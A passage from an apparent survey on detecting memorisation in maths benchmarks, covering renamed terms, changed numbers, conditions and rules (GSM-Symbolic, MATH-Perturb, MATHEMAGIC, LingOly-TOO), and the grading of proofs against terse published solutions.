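Anyone familiar with the Peano axioms can see that zK is addition, Wq is zero and pT means "the next number". A model that has seen solutions to the game could then reuse a memorized proof with the new names substituted. Li reports that no model translated the names back or mentioned Peano, but a model can use a pattern without mentioning it.

### LingOly-TOO

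The linguistics benchmark *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence on how much harder renaming makes a problem for people. It is based on 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad. A typical problem gives phrases in an unfamiliar language with translations, and the solver has to work out the rules and translate new phrases. A model that knows the language can skip the reasoning, so the team removed the language's name and respelled each language by swapping its letters, in up to six different ways per problem.

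Letters cannot be swapped freely, because some rules depend on their sounds. In Turkish, the ending that means "without" is -siz after e or i, -suz after o or u, -süz after ö or ü, and -sız after a or ı. A swap can exchange one of these pairs of vowels for another but must keep each pair together, or the rule becomes much harder to find. The team wrote a separate set of permitted swaps for every problem and left personal names and helpful borrowed words unchanged. Two medallists from the international competition checked a sample of the problems and confirmed that the same reasoning still solved them.

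The leading models scored about 0.59 out of 1 on the originals, and GPT-5 had the best score on the respelled versions, 0.48. Scores fell especially far for some widely spoken languages, by an average of 0.59 on a Japanese problem and 0.57 on an Italian one. This suggests that the models had been using their knowledge of those languages.

Scores also fell on five problems from the 2025 competition, from 0.25 to 0.20 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on and from 0.16 to 0.09 for GPT-4o. The team obtained these problems before they appeared online, so stored solutions cannot explain the losses. In mathematics, too, a model may do worse on a new problem when a familiar term is missing, because it knows useful facts under that name.

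To measure the added difficulty, Khouja and colleagues gave 172 people who spoke only English one problem each, chosen at random from six easy ones, in either its original or respelled version. Those given the respelled version scored 5.8 percentage points lower (p = 0.059). They didn't know the languages in the problems, so if the difference is real, the respelling itself made the problems harder. On the same six problems, respelling lowered the models' scores by 8.6 points on average and reasoning models' scores by 5.8, the same as for the people.

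The added difficulty is therefore enough to explain the reasoning models' drop in scores on these problems. The comparison with people is rough because most people scored close to zero even though the problems were easy, so their scores had little room to fall. But few renaming studies have tested people at all, and a similar trial would be useful in mathematics.

### What survives renaming

Renaming a term disrupts recall that depends on its name. A model that has memorized the string "relatively prime to the product of the first 20 positive integers" will not be able to match it to the "trelvish" version. If the model knows facts about relatively prime numbers but cannot connect them with a plain definition, it will have to reason from the definition. Doing well on renamed problems shows that a model can solve them without the original names, as the reasoning models tested so far mostly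 can.

Renaming terms leaves a problem's structure unchanged, and a model may recognise that structure. The "trelvish" problem still mentions the product of the first 20 positive integers and asks for the smallest integer above 1 with a certain property. Once a model has read the definition, it can recall the answer or the next-prime method, just as it can after decoding an encoded problem.

Models sometimes translate names back. Hao and colleagues noticed that models continuing the solution with the "coefalpha randomly chosen point" often restored the article "a" and the original variable names. When they told o3 to replace garbled names with clear symbols before solving, its score on 100 problems rose from 48% to 58%, though the gain could be due to chance (p = 0.077).

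A model that scores well on renamed problems may therefore still be recalling both the answer and the method. Renaming is most useful where names carry much of the information, as in a problem built on a technical term or a formal library of named theorems. It has no effect on problems like the buoy one, which have no symbols or specialised terms to replace.

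## Changing the numbers, conditions or rules

Changing a number, condition or rule, rather than the notation or names, gives a problem a new answer, so a grader can recognise the old answer as a mistake. A wrong reply to a reworded problem could have almost any cause, but a model that gives the source problem's exact answer to a changed problem has probably drawn on the source problem in some way.

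### Recognising an old answer

Changing the number tests whether a model is recalling the answer, but not whether it is recalling a method. In the running example, when 20 is changed to 30, a model that recalls the answer still replies 23 and is marked wrong. A model that just takes the next prime after the last number in the product replies 31 and is marked correct.

Changing the condition tests whether a model is recalling a method. Suppose the question asks for the smallest composite number (an integer above 1 that is not prime) that is relatively prime to the product of the first 20 positive integers. All of its prime factors must be above 19, so the answer is 23 × 23 = 529. A model that replies 23 has probably applied the old method without noticing that 23 is prime, but it could also have recalled the old answer. Changing the number and the condition together distinguishes these two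 errors.

| Question | Correct answer | Reply from answer recall | Reply from the next-prime method |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 20 integers (source) | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| First 22 integers | 23 | 23 | 23 |
| First 30 integers | 31 | 23 | 31 |
| First 20 integers, composite | 529 | 23 | 23 |
| First 30 integers, composite | 961 | 23 | 31 |

Changing a number automatically can leave the answer the same, as in the row for 22. Neither 21 nor 22 is prime, so the answer is still 23, and the variant tests nothing new. A program should check that each new number changes the answer.

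The builder can also remove a condition so that the problem has no answer. Without the number 20, nobody can say which product the question means, and a model that replies 23 has probably filled in the gap from memory. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) includes such unanswerable variants among its altered competition problems. On one problem, Qwen3.5's accuracy fell from 100% to 10%. A model may fail such a test only because it assumes every question has an answer, so the builder should record what it replies and not just whether it objects.

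The old-answer rate puts a number on this kind of error. It is

R = k/n,

where n is the number of variants whose correct answer differs from the source problem's, and k is the number of those variants to which the model gives the source problem's answer. Dividing k by the number of errors instead answers a different question, and it can make a strong model look bad. A model that makes only ten errors, two of them old answers, has a share of 20%.

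Some matches will be accidental, especially when the old answer is a common number such as 0 or 2. To estimate how many, the builder can write two variants of each source problem, keep both private and count how often the model answers one with the correct answer to the other. The model cannot have memorized that answer from the private variant, so only the excess of old answers over this baseline suggests recall of the source problem. A low rate of old answers does not rule out recall, because a model can recall the old solution and adapt it to the changed problem.

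### GSM-Symbolic and its re-analysis

The best-known experiment with changed numbers is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of more than 8,000 school word problems, into templates. Each template had slots for names and numbers, and conditions that kept the answer sensible, such as requiring one number to divide another. The team at Apple filled each template in 50 ways and tested 25 models on the resulting 5,000 variants.

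A program confirmed that each template's original numbers met its conditions and produced the original answer. People read ten variants of each template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

All 25 models scored lower on the variants than on the source questions, although the drop was negligible for some, such as GPT-4o. Changing numbers lowered scores more than changing names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that test questions had leaked into training data. They also hypothesised, much more boldly, that current models cannot perform genuine logical reasoning and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

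The second claim attracted a lot of attention, but a re-analysis has since weakened the evidence for it. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models. The 50 variants of one template are not 50 independent questions, because a template that is hard with one set of numbers is usually hard with another. They therefore fitted a mixed-effects model, a statistical model that gives each template its own level of difficulty:

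log(p/(1 − p)) = a + b·v + u_t.

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, v is 0 for a source question and 1 for a variant, u_t is how easy template t is, and b is the effect of being a variant. The model was fitted separately to each of 2,000 random samples of templates to see how much b could vary by chance.

The effect was statistically significant for only eight of the 20 models, even with no correction for multiple tests. It was significant for two more in an earlier version of the analysis, which used a single fit per model.

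They also found that the numbers in the variants tend to be larger than those in the source questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues had deliberately chosen ranges close to the originals and reported no significant increase. A standard comparison of the two distributions gave a value of 0.12, which means that at some point the shares of numbers below a given size differ by 12 percentage points. To measure the load of large numbers in a question, Długosz and colleagues added up their logarithms:

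γ = Σ log₁₀ n.

A question containing 15, 4 and 120 has a γ of about 3.9, and each extra digit in one of its numbers adds 1. Adding γ to the statistical model made the variant effect non-significant for four of the eight language models. A language model that makes a mistake in a longer multiplication may still have interpreted the question correctly.

The eight models also seem to have had different problems. The small model phi-2 showed no significant effect when it wrote a short program to do the arithmetic, so calculation was probably its weakness. Gemma-2b did better when the worked examples in the prompt listed the known quantities under a heading. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B were the only models for which Długosz and colleagues found no better explanation than patterns learned in training.

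The other 12 models in the re-analysis may also have lost accuracy. The score on the source questions rests on only 100 answers, so a real loss of a few points could easily fail to reach significance. The original study did find losses for every model, but the models all answered the same 100 source questions, which may happen to have convenient numbers. Changed numbers probably hurt some small models of that period, partly because the arithmetic was harder, but the experiment doesn't support a general conclusion about reasoning. All 20 models have fewer than 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and are now old.

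Mirzadeh and colleagues also pointed to the spread between sets of variants. Gemma2-9B's accuracy differed by more than 12 points between its best and worst sets of 100 questions, and Phi-3.5-mini's by about 15. But if a model solves 80% of questions and each answer is independent, scores on sets of 100 have a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2/100) = 0.04,

or 4 points, and the best of 50 sets will typically beat the worst by about 18. The true chance spread is smaller, since all the sets share the same templates. Still, occasional slips could produce much of what the team observed.

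Newer benchmarks of this kind report similar losses. *GSM-SEM* (2026) changes both the meaning and the wording of GSM8K questions. The 14 models it tests are less accurate on the variants, and the drop is larger when the numbers also change. Larger numbers could explain some of that drop by making the arithmetic harder, so their size needs to be checked before the drop is attributed to recall.

### Clauses that should not matter

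The largest drops in accuracy in *GSM-Symbolic* came from adding an irrelevant clause. One question asks how many kiwis a boy has after three days of picking, and mentions that five of them were smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. Accuracy fell by up to 65%, and GPT-4o's fell from 94.9% to 63.0%.

This is a different kind of test because the clause leaves the answer unchanged, so recalling the answer would help the model. The test might detect a form of method recall, the habit of using every number in a school problem because such problems rarely contain irrelevant ones.

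Apple did not release these questions, so a replication in March 2026 used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new clauses for 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, of which 945 were usable. On the full set, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each clause was irrelevant and passed only 117 of the 945. Most of the others were ambiguous. For instance, officials might later reclassify three of a basketball player's baskets as two-pointers, which a sensible reader would take into account when adding up the points. On the 117 clear questions, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between zero and two points of accuracy, which is indistinguishable from no loss.

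Ambiguity is therefore a serious alternative explanation for the original result. But the audit could have filtered out some fair questions that would have caught real errors, because a clause that misleads language models may also look relevant to the language model doing the audit. Claude Opus, the other auditor, passed 36% of the clauses, and the drop was still indistinguishable from zero. The replication also cannot show how many of Apple's unreleased questions were ambiguous. The kiwi question isn't really ambiguous, since small kiwis still count as kiwis.

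A builder can avoid much of this trouble by constructing the problem before writing it in words. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) represents each problem as a graph whose nodes are quantities and whose edges are the operations between them. The program adds extra quantities off the path to the answer, so they cannot change the answer. The wording can still suggest a connection that the graph does not contain, so someone should read the finished question.

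### MATH-Perturb

Changing only the numbers in a problem usually leaves the method intact. For *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), twelve annotators, all PhD students, altered 279 of the hardest problems in MATH in two ways. The simple change left the original method usable. The hard change made that method fail, although it also altered little of the text. Both versions had to have a different answer from the original, and a second annotator checked each one.

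One illustration asks for the range of a function, meaning all the values it can take. The original is

y = (x² + 3x + 2)/(x + 1).

The top factors into (x + 1)(x + 2), so the function equals x + 2 everywhere except at x = −1, where it is undefined. It therefore takes every value except 1. The simple change replaces the bottom with x + 2, and the same cancellation gives every value except −1. The hard change replaces it with x. Now nothing cancels, and a value y is possible only if x² + (3 − y)x + 2 = 0 has a real solution, which requires (3 − y)² ≥ 8. The range excludes everything between 3 − 2√2 and 3 + 2√2, or roughly 0.17 and 5.83. GPT-4o tried to use the old shortcut on this version. (The February 2025 version of *MATH-Perturb* itself gives wrong answers to the first two questions, apparently by confusing the range with the set of permitted x values.)

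The table shows accuracy in per cent for seven of the 18 models, followed by the number of errors that matched the source problem's answer.

| Model | Source | Simple | Hard | Old answers among errors, simple | Old answers among errors, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 | 0 of 14 | 9 of 60 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 | 2 of 25 | 10 of 61 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 | 4 of 106 | 14 of 169 |
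| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 | 6 of 116 | 13 of 171 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 58.8 | 51.6 | 27.2 | 6 of 135 | 10 of 203 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 | 13 of 191 | 18 of 251 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.1 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 13 of 258 | 14 of 263 |

All 18 models scored 5 to 32 points lower on the hard variants than on the source problems. The drops in the paper's abstract, 16.49 points for o1-mini and 12.9 for Gemini, are measured from the simple variants. That is the better comparison because both sets of variants were new.

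The simple changes give the clearest evidence of recall, though only for some models. Developers may use the training part of MATH to train models, but should not use the test part. MetaMath-13B, a small model specialised in mathematics, solved 32.3% of the source problems from the training part but only 5.2% of those from the test part. After the simple changes, it solved 7.3% and 7.8% respectively, so its advantage on the training problems vanished even though the same methods still worked. Llama-3.1-8B lost about 10 percentage points on the training problems and gained about 2 on the test problems. Difficulty is unlikely to explain this pattern unless the annotators happened to make harder changes to the training problems. The strongest models showed little of this pattern, and o1-mini did slightly better on the simple variants than on the source problems.

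The hard changes are more difficult to interpret because the annotators were supposed to make the problems require deeper mathematics, so even a model with no memory of MATH would lose points. *Beyond Normalization* (2026), a paper on training methods, uses the two sets for this reason, as pairs of similar-looking problems where one is harder. The score drop alone is therefore weak evidence of recall, and the errors are more useful.

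On the hard set, the old-answer rate ranged from 1.8% for o1-preview to 6.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. For o1-mini it was 9 out of 279, or 3.2%. As a share of errors, the figure was 15% for o1-mini and 7% for Llama, which would make the stronger model look more dependent on memory. Even if all nine of o1-mini's old answers came from recall, its other 51 errors would need another explanation. But the rate misses some cases where a model recalls an old method, because applying that method to new numbers can produce a new wrong answer.

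Huang and colleagues therefore read some of the wrong solutions. In one source problem, ten people sit around a table, and the task is to find the probability that three people chosen at random sit together. Of the 120 groups of three, 10 sit together, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in order, and the first must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must therefore be in the middle, which happens in a third of the cases where the three sit together, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reduced the new condition to "all three sit together" and answered 1/12. It was right in ten of 20 attempts, and the researchers attributed three of the ten errors to this mistake.

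In another case, the source problem is to find all integers n that satisfy an equation, and the variant is to find the smallest n that satisfies a similar one. The correct answer is 10. In five of 20 attempts, o1-mini solved the new equation correctly but answered with both solutions, 10 and 13. Huang and colleagues attribute this to memory of the original question. That is quite possible, but "find all solutions" is such a common request that the model may have followed a general pattern instead.

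From 20 inspected errors, they estimate that memorisation caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's. With so small a sample, the first figure could be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. The estimates also depend on readers' judgements, since a model that overlooks a new condition may simply have misread the problem. The individual cases are more convincing than the percentages, and show that some models treated a changed problem as the original one. The models almost never did this by copying text. Among all the replies that gave the original problem's answer, the team found only one, from Gemma-2-9b, that was identical to the model's reply to the original problem.

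The team also put the source problem and its solution in the prompt. Claude's accuracy rose from 58% to 83% on the simple set and from 39% to 49% on the hard set. The hard score for o1-mini did not change, because 24 problems went from wrong to right and 24 from right to wrong. Huang and colleagues conclude that the old solution can mislead a model. However, some of the 24 new errors could be ordinary variation between attempts, and the team did not repeat the test without the solution to measure that variation. In a separate comparison on the hard set, most models gained more from the original problem and solution than from a random example in the same subject. The old solutions evidently still contained useful ideas, even where the complete method no longer worked.

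### Scores in 2026

The source problems are now largely too easy for frontier models. Vals AI's *MATH 500* (2026) lists Gemini 3 Pro at 96.4%, Grok 4 at 96.2% and GPT-5 at 96.0% in January, and the company no longer runs that test on new models. Huang and colleagues' project page covers newer reasoning models than the paper, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but these date from early 2025.

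The scores from 2026 come mainly from research on small open models. In Wizwand's *Mathematical Problem Solving on MATH-Perturb MP-hard* (2026), a page that collects results, the best score from February is 56.3%, for a version of the DeepMath model. The same version scores 72.8% in Wizwand's *Mathematical Problem Solving on MATH-Perturb MP-simple* (2026). This 16.5-point gap matches o1-mini's, probably by coincidence. *Seirênes* (2026), a method for training models to resist distractions, also uses both sets but reports only absolute accuracy. This is reasonable for measuring progress, but a single accuracy figure cannot show whether a model relies on the source problems.

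Models that now prove major theorems would presumably solve nearly all of the hard set. A model that scored 98% would make about six errors, too few to estimate what share are old answers. The variants have also been public since early 2025, so a newer model may have memorized both the old and new answers. The design is still sound, but testing a current model would require harder source problems and private variants.

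### Changing the rules of arithmetic

O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025), in *MATHEMAGIC*, changed what the symbols mean. They took simple calculations from GSM8K solutions and applied nine new rules, with details such as the constant to add chosen at random. Some of the rules change 123 + 10 = 133 as follows:

| Rule | New result |
|---|---|
| The plus sign means multiplication | 1230 |
| Swap the digits 1 and 2, calculate, and swap them back in the result | 133 |
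| Reverse the digits of every number, including the result | 223 |
| Add 5 to the result | 138 |
| Change the sign of the result | −133 |
| Give the remainder after division by 11 | 1 |

The team calls it a reversion error when a model answers by ordinary arithmetic. This is the counterpart of an old answer, but it shows that the model has fallen back on a familiar rule, not that it has stored a particular problem.

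The main complication is that the standard answer is sometimes still correct by coincidence. The second rule in the table, for example, gives 133, the same as ordinary arithmetic. This happens for about 20% of the test items, so a model that ignores the new rules completely scores about 20%. The sample prompt in the paper's appendix has the same defect, since it exchanges the digits 1 and 7 and asks for 11 + 77, which becomes 77 + 11 and is 88 either way.

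O'Brien and colleagues tested models on five sets of 405 items in two settings. The prompt either stated the rule or gave solved examples from which the model had to infer it. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Rule stated, no examples | Rule stated, 512 examples | Rule not stated, 8 examples | Rule not stated, 512 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.7 | 96.4 | 73.3 | 87.2 |
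| GPT-5-nano | 83.5 | 86.6 | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.4 | 76.9 | 40.3 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 81.7 | 81.8 | 40.8 | 51.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.5 | 72.2 | 29.1 | 38.7 |

If GPT-5 got all the coincidental items right, its 83.7% corresponds to about 80% on the items where the rule mattered, so it could apply most of the new rules from a description alone. Its score rose by almost 13 points when it also saw 512 examples, which may mean that some descriptions were unclear. In the paper's table, a digit swap changes the result as well as the question, but a sample prompt that exchanges 1 and 7 swaps only the question, giving 10 × 3 = 210 instead of 270. A model that read only "the digits 1 and 7 were exchanged" could reasonably choose either answer.

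As Qwen2.5-72B saw more examples, it also reverted to ordinary arithmetic less often under most rules and made more failed attempts at the new rule. This change can't be seen from the score alone, since both errors count as wrong. Reversion stayed common when the rule swapped or reversed digits, even with 512 examples. These operations are awkward for a model that receives numbers as tokens, so it may have returned to ordinary arithmetic after failing to carry them out.

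Training on mathematics did not help. With 64 examples and no stated rule, the general version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.7%. The mathematical version scored 20.4%, about what a model would get by ignoring the examples. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that mathematical training damaged general reasoning. It may have had a narrower effect, such as making the model less likely to accept that a plus sign can mean anything other than addition. The study did not test people, who would surely also revert to ordinary arithmetic sometimes.

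### Random variables and new combinations

RV-Bench generates questions with random values for their variables, so a model has to understand a question's general pattern to answer its many versions correctly. In tests of more than 30 models on over 1,000 such questions, models did better on kinds of data they had probably seen before than on unfamiliar ones. Skill at one type of problem carried over to similar types only to a limited extent, although more computation at test time helped.

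OMEGA tests whether a model can combine skills it learned separately. Its problems also come from programs, so researchers can train a model on two skills and then test it on a problem that needs both, which no single stored method can solve. But such a problem has no source problem and so no old answer, so a failure doesn't show whether the model fell back on something it had stored. Combining two skills also adds steps, which could lower the score by themselves.

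### Keeping the difficulty equal

The main drawback of changing a problem's mathematics is that the variant may be harder, as with about half of the rewritten Putnam problems. People who write competition problems choose numbers that factor, cancel or divide neatly, and an arbitrary change usually removes this property. To interpret a score drop, a test builder has to match the variant to the original in at least the size of the numbers, the number of steps and the clarity of the wording.

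Number size is the easiest factor to control. A program can calculate γ for the source problem and discard variants whose value differs by more than a small amount. It should also check the intermediate results, because two small numbers in the question can produce a very large one in the solution. If the test is not about arithmetic, the builder can let the model use a calculator, but a general programming tool is riskier. Huang and colleagues allowed no tools because a brute-force search would have solved many of their problems.

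To check whether a change alters the number of steps, the builder has to write out a full solution to each version and compare them. Asking for 529 instead of 23 adds a step, since the solver has to find the smallest suitable prime and then square it. To check for ambiguity, several people should solve each variant without seeing the reference solution. If two of them defend different answers, the builder should rewrite the question or drop it.

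Problems matched by number of steps can still differ in difficulty, and a computer's solving time is a poor measure of that difficulty. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (2026) compared logic problems that differed by up to a factor of 51 in the work they required from a conventional solving program. Problems that were harder for the program were not consistently harder for the three language models tested. Relabelling the variables and shuffling the parts of a formula, which changes nothing logically, sharply altered one model's answers. It is better to measure difficulty with people, or with models that are unlikely to have seen the source problems.

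Automatic rewriting needs particular care. In *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (2026), AI agents repeatedly rewrote computer science problems to make them harder for models. Average accuracy fell from 86.0% to 56.4% on problems that have fast algorithms, and from 61.4% to 41.9% on problems with no known fast algorithm. The paper suggests that familiar textbook phrasing had helped the models more with the first group. This may well be right, but a search for wordings that make models fail will also find wordings that are confusing for other reasons.

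Comparing two variants can avoid the problem. In the running example, the composite questions about the first 20 and the first 30 integers need the same steps, and squaring 31 is about as easy as squaring 23. Blindly using the next-prime method gives 23 on the first question and 31 on the second, but only 23 is also a published answer. If a model gives the unsquared prime much more often on the first question than on the second, and the same happens across many such pairs, the excess is probably due to answer recall.

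## Using problems whose published solutions are terse

A test builder can also leave a problem unchanged, ask for a full proof, and choose a problem whose published solution is too short to earn full marks. Frieder and colleagues had this in mind when they gave the olympiad part of GHOSTS the label "succinct solution". Written out, the argument has four steps:

1. Arthur Engel's *Problem-Solving Strategies* gives extremely concise solutions.
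2. A model that only repeated one of them would not show that it understood the problem.
3. The model has no fuller solution to repeat.
4. A complete and correct proof must therefore contain something that the model supplied itself.

Frieder and colleagues state only the first two, but the fourth does not follow without the third.

### What the model can still recall

Anyone with the book can check the first step, but the second depends on the grader. Readers of olympiad books are used to filling in gaps, and a grader who does the same might accept a copied book solution as complete. Before marking any answers, the test's builder therefore has to decide how much detail a proof needs.

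The third step is the weakest, because people often publish longer solutions elsewhere. The organisers of the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) publish no solutions, but Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, found full solutions to the 2025 problems, mainly on the Art of Problem Solving forums. Engel's book dates from 1998, so forum users have had far longer to write up its problems. Some evidence also suggests that published proofs help models. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, had experts grade 435 proofs that three models wrote for 145 competition problems. All three models scored lower on problems released after their training cutoffs, although those problems may also have been harder.

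Even if the model has seen only the terse solution, the part it supplies may be trivial. One GHOSTS problem starts with n ones on a blackboard. In each move you erase two numbers, a and b, and write (a + b)/4 in their place. After n − 1 moves one number is left, and the task is to prove that it is at least 1/n. A terse solution could consist of the inequality

1/a + 1/b ≥ 4/(a + b)

and the remark that the sum of the reciprocals therefore never increases. A full proof adds that the inequality follows from (a − b)² ≥ 0, that the sum starts at n, and that the last number x must then satisfy 1/x ≤ n. These additions are routine. The hard part is thinking of the reciprocals, and the terse solution gives that away. A model that has memorised it needs only method recall and a little algebra to earn full marks.

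Short final answers are even easier to recall or guess. In another GHOSTS problem, the task is to decide whether certain repainting moves can turn an ordinary chessboard into one with a single black square. The answer is no, but a random guess between yes and no would be right half the time, so graders should give all the marks for the reasoning.

Test builders should therefore look for solutions that omit a hard step, since omitting only routine steps gives little protection.

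### The olympiad results of 2023

Frieder and colleagues could hardly test their argument about how to interpret a complete proof, because ChatGPT produced almost no complete proofs. On the olympiad problems, 75% of the ratings for the 9 January version were 2, meaning that the answer showed no promise. One answer earned a 4 and none earned a 5. GPT-4 also fell short of the pass mark on a small sample of these problems.

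ChatGPT often tried induction, in which you prove a statement for the smallest case and then show that each case implies the next. The raters found these attempts very far from the book's solutions and easily spotted mistakes in them. On the blackboard problem, ChatGPT assumed the result for k ones and tried to deduce it for k + 1. But after the first move the board holds k − 1 ones and a 1/2, so the assumption about a board of ones no longer applies. ChatGPT also called (a + b)/4 the average of a and b. This answer was among the three best olympiad answers that the team printed.

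Another of the three problems starts with the integers 1 to n in any order. A move swaps two neighbours, and the task is to prove that an odd number of moves never restores the initial order. ChatGPT used the right approach, which is to track whether the number of out-of-order pairs is odd or even. It then claimed that a swap leaves this parity unchanged, but every swap changes it. It still concluded correctly that an odd number of swaps makes it odd. The model seems to have recalled the approach without the reason it works.

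ChatGPT answered yes to the chessboard problem, but the correct answer is no. Repainting a row, a column or a 2 × 2 square always changes the number of black squares by an even amount, so the board can't go from 32 black squares to one. Raters recorded eight cases in which ChatGPT misunderstood or ignored a problem's rules, more than in any other part of GHOSTS. Adding "Prove that" or asking for a step-by-step solution raised the ratings only slightly. These prompt changes reduced the number of false statements and wrong computations but increased the number of errors in logic.

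These failures suggest that ChatGPT was not reciting Engel's book, but they don't show whether a stronger model that gave a correct proof would have worked it out itself.

### A marking scheme for the running example

In the relatively-prime problem, a terse solution might be "23, the next prime". It doesn't explain why 2 to 20 fail, why 21 and 22 fail, or why 23 succeeds. A grader can turn these three missing explanations into a marking scheme worth 7 points, the usual maximum for an olympiad problem.

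| Claim | Points | Sufficient reason | Insufficient reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 20 fail | 2 | Each is one of the numbers multiplied, so it divides the product | "They obviously share factors" |
| 21 and 22 fail | 2 | 21 is divisible by 3 and 22 by 2, and both 3 and 2 divide the product | "They are not prime" |
| 23 succeeds | 3 | 23 is prime and divides none of the numbers from 1 to 20, so it does not divide their product | "23 is prime" (1 point) |

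Saying "they are not prime" is not enough, because 529 is not prime either but is relatively prime to the product. A model that repeats the terse solution scores 1 point out of 7.

The scheme also has to allow other proofs. A solver who shows that a suitable integer can have only prime factors above 19 has proved the first two claims together and earns all four of their points. For the third claim, a solver might calculate that the product leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 23. Since 23 is prime and does not divide the product, the two have no common factor greater than 1, so this proof also earns full marks.

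ChatGPT's answer in GHOSTS is harder to mark because it named the right checks without showing any of them. Under the grading rule in *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a large collection of graded model proofs, a proof loses about one point for skipping a step that follows with little reasoning, but gets a very poor grade if it calls a step trivial when it isn't or omits a long calculation. ChatGPT might then keep one point for each of the first two claims. It would get nothing for the third, because it neither calculated the common factor of 23 and a 19-digit number nor mentioned that 23 is prime. Its total would be 2 points out of 7. The rule is fair only if the prompt tells the model not to skip steps, as the prompts for that collection did.

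### Grading against an incomplete reference

The same approach works for harder problems. Ma and colleagues print a reference solution to a USAMO problem about polynomials that reduces the general case to a simpler one in a single sentence. Their grading scheme gives this reduction 1 point. A proof that does not justify it can score at most 6 out of 7, and an unjustified "without loss of generality" earns no credit, so a model that copied the reference closely might lose a point. Three later steps are worth 2 points each, and either of two standard proofs is accepted for the last. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes from the reference solutions, and experts judged about 85% of them to be reasonable and of high quality. When the reference is terse, the model writing the scheme must also supply the missing steps, so a mathematician should check each scheme.

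A grader can ask about a step that an answer leaves out. Frieder and colleagues allowed no follow-up questions, so their raters could not tell whether ChatGPT could have supplied a missing step. A question such as "Why does 21 fail?" would settle this, but it would also reveal to the model which step is missing. The grader should therefore write the questions before seeing any answers, put the same ones to every model, and score the replies separately from the proof.

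The grader can also measure how much of the published solution reappears in the answer. *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for computer code, divides each text into overlapping runs of 12 tokens and computes

|G ∩ R| / |G|,

where G is the collection of runs in the generated text and R the collection in the reference. This formula suits terse solutions badly. Suppose, counting words as tokens, that a 300-word proof contains a 30-word book solution verbatim. A text of L words has L − 11 such runs, so the proof has 289 and the book solution 19, and the score is only 19/289, or 6.6%. Dividing by the number of runs in R gives 100%, which is the figure the grader wants. No such measure can help with "23, the next prime", which is shorter than a single run.

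Measuring overlap also requires a baseline. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing style in research papers, compares generated papers with their sources in runs of 8 and 13 words. It leaves out every run that also occurs in the abstract the model was given, and repeats the comparison with an unrelated paper to see how much overlap arises by chance. For a proof, the runs to leave out are those that occur in the problem statement. Stock phrases can still inflate the overlap. In *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025), a set of engineering problems, the item with the most overlap had 159 matches with a collection of research papers, and the retained matches came from the standard notation for a graph.

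Low overlap does not rule out recall, since a model can reword a proof. For proofs in Lean, *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (2026) favours comparing the earlier results on which two proofs depend, which would detect a reworded copy. But two people who independently find the obvious proof will also use the same results. Matches are especially ambiguous for short proofs. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) compares generated proofs about an operating system with the published ones, and finds that similarity falls as proofs get longer. Among proofs of one or two lines, 16.7% were identical to the published proof, perhaps only because there are few ways to write them.

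### Restoring deleted steps

Another method is to delete part of a proof and ask the model to restore it, as Frieder and colleagues did in the Holes-in-Proofs part of GHOSTS. The proofs came from two textbooks, a question-and-answer site and the MATH dataset. The team made the holes by replacing a passage with a marker, stopping the proof early, or asking directly for a condition or result that the proof used.

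ChatGPT mostly scored above the pass mark on such tasks. It recognised well-known results, and could, for example, restore an equation from the mean value theorem. Its algebra was erratic. One proof derived a general formula for sums of the form r + 2r² + 3r³ + … and left the model to evaluate

2/3² + 4/3³ + 6/3⁴ + ….

The answer is 1/2, but ChatGPT put r = 2/3 into the formula instead of 1/3 and got 2. Another task was to count the positive integers below 100 divisible by both 3 and 4. The prompt included the end of the solution, which gave the correct answer of 8, but ChatGPT still concluded that there were none.

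Deleting a step from a published proof is a weak test of reasoning, because a model that has memorised the proof can restore the step word for word. *FormalTCS* (2026), a benchmark in theoretical computer science, uses the completion test on proofs to check for memorisation. A builder should instead write a full version of a terse solution, keep it private, and delete a step that the published version never contained. In the running example, the deleted step could be the explanation of why 21 and 22 fail.

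### Proof scores in 2025 and 2026

Petrov and colleagues found that models could be much worse at writing proofs than at finding answers. By early 2025 the leading models scored about as well as top contestants on the AIME, where only the final answer counts. The team gave the six USAMO problems to 11 models, four times each, and two experts marked every proof. The best result was 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%, by a version of DeepSeek-R1 released two months after the contest. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 25%, and seven models scored below 5%.

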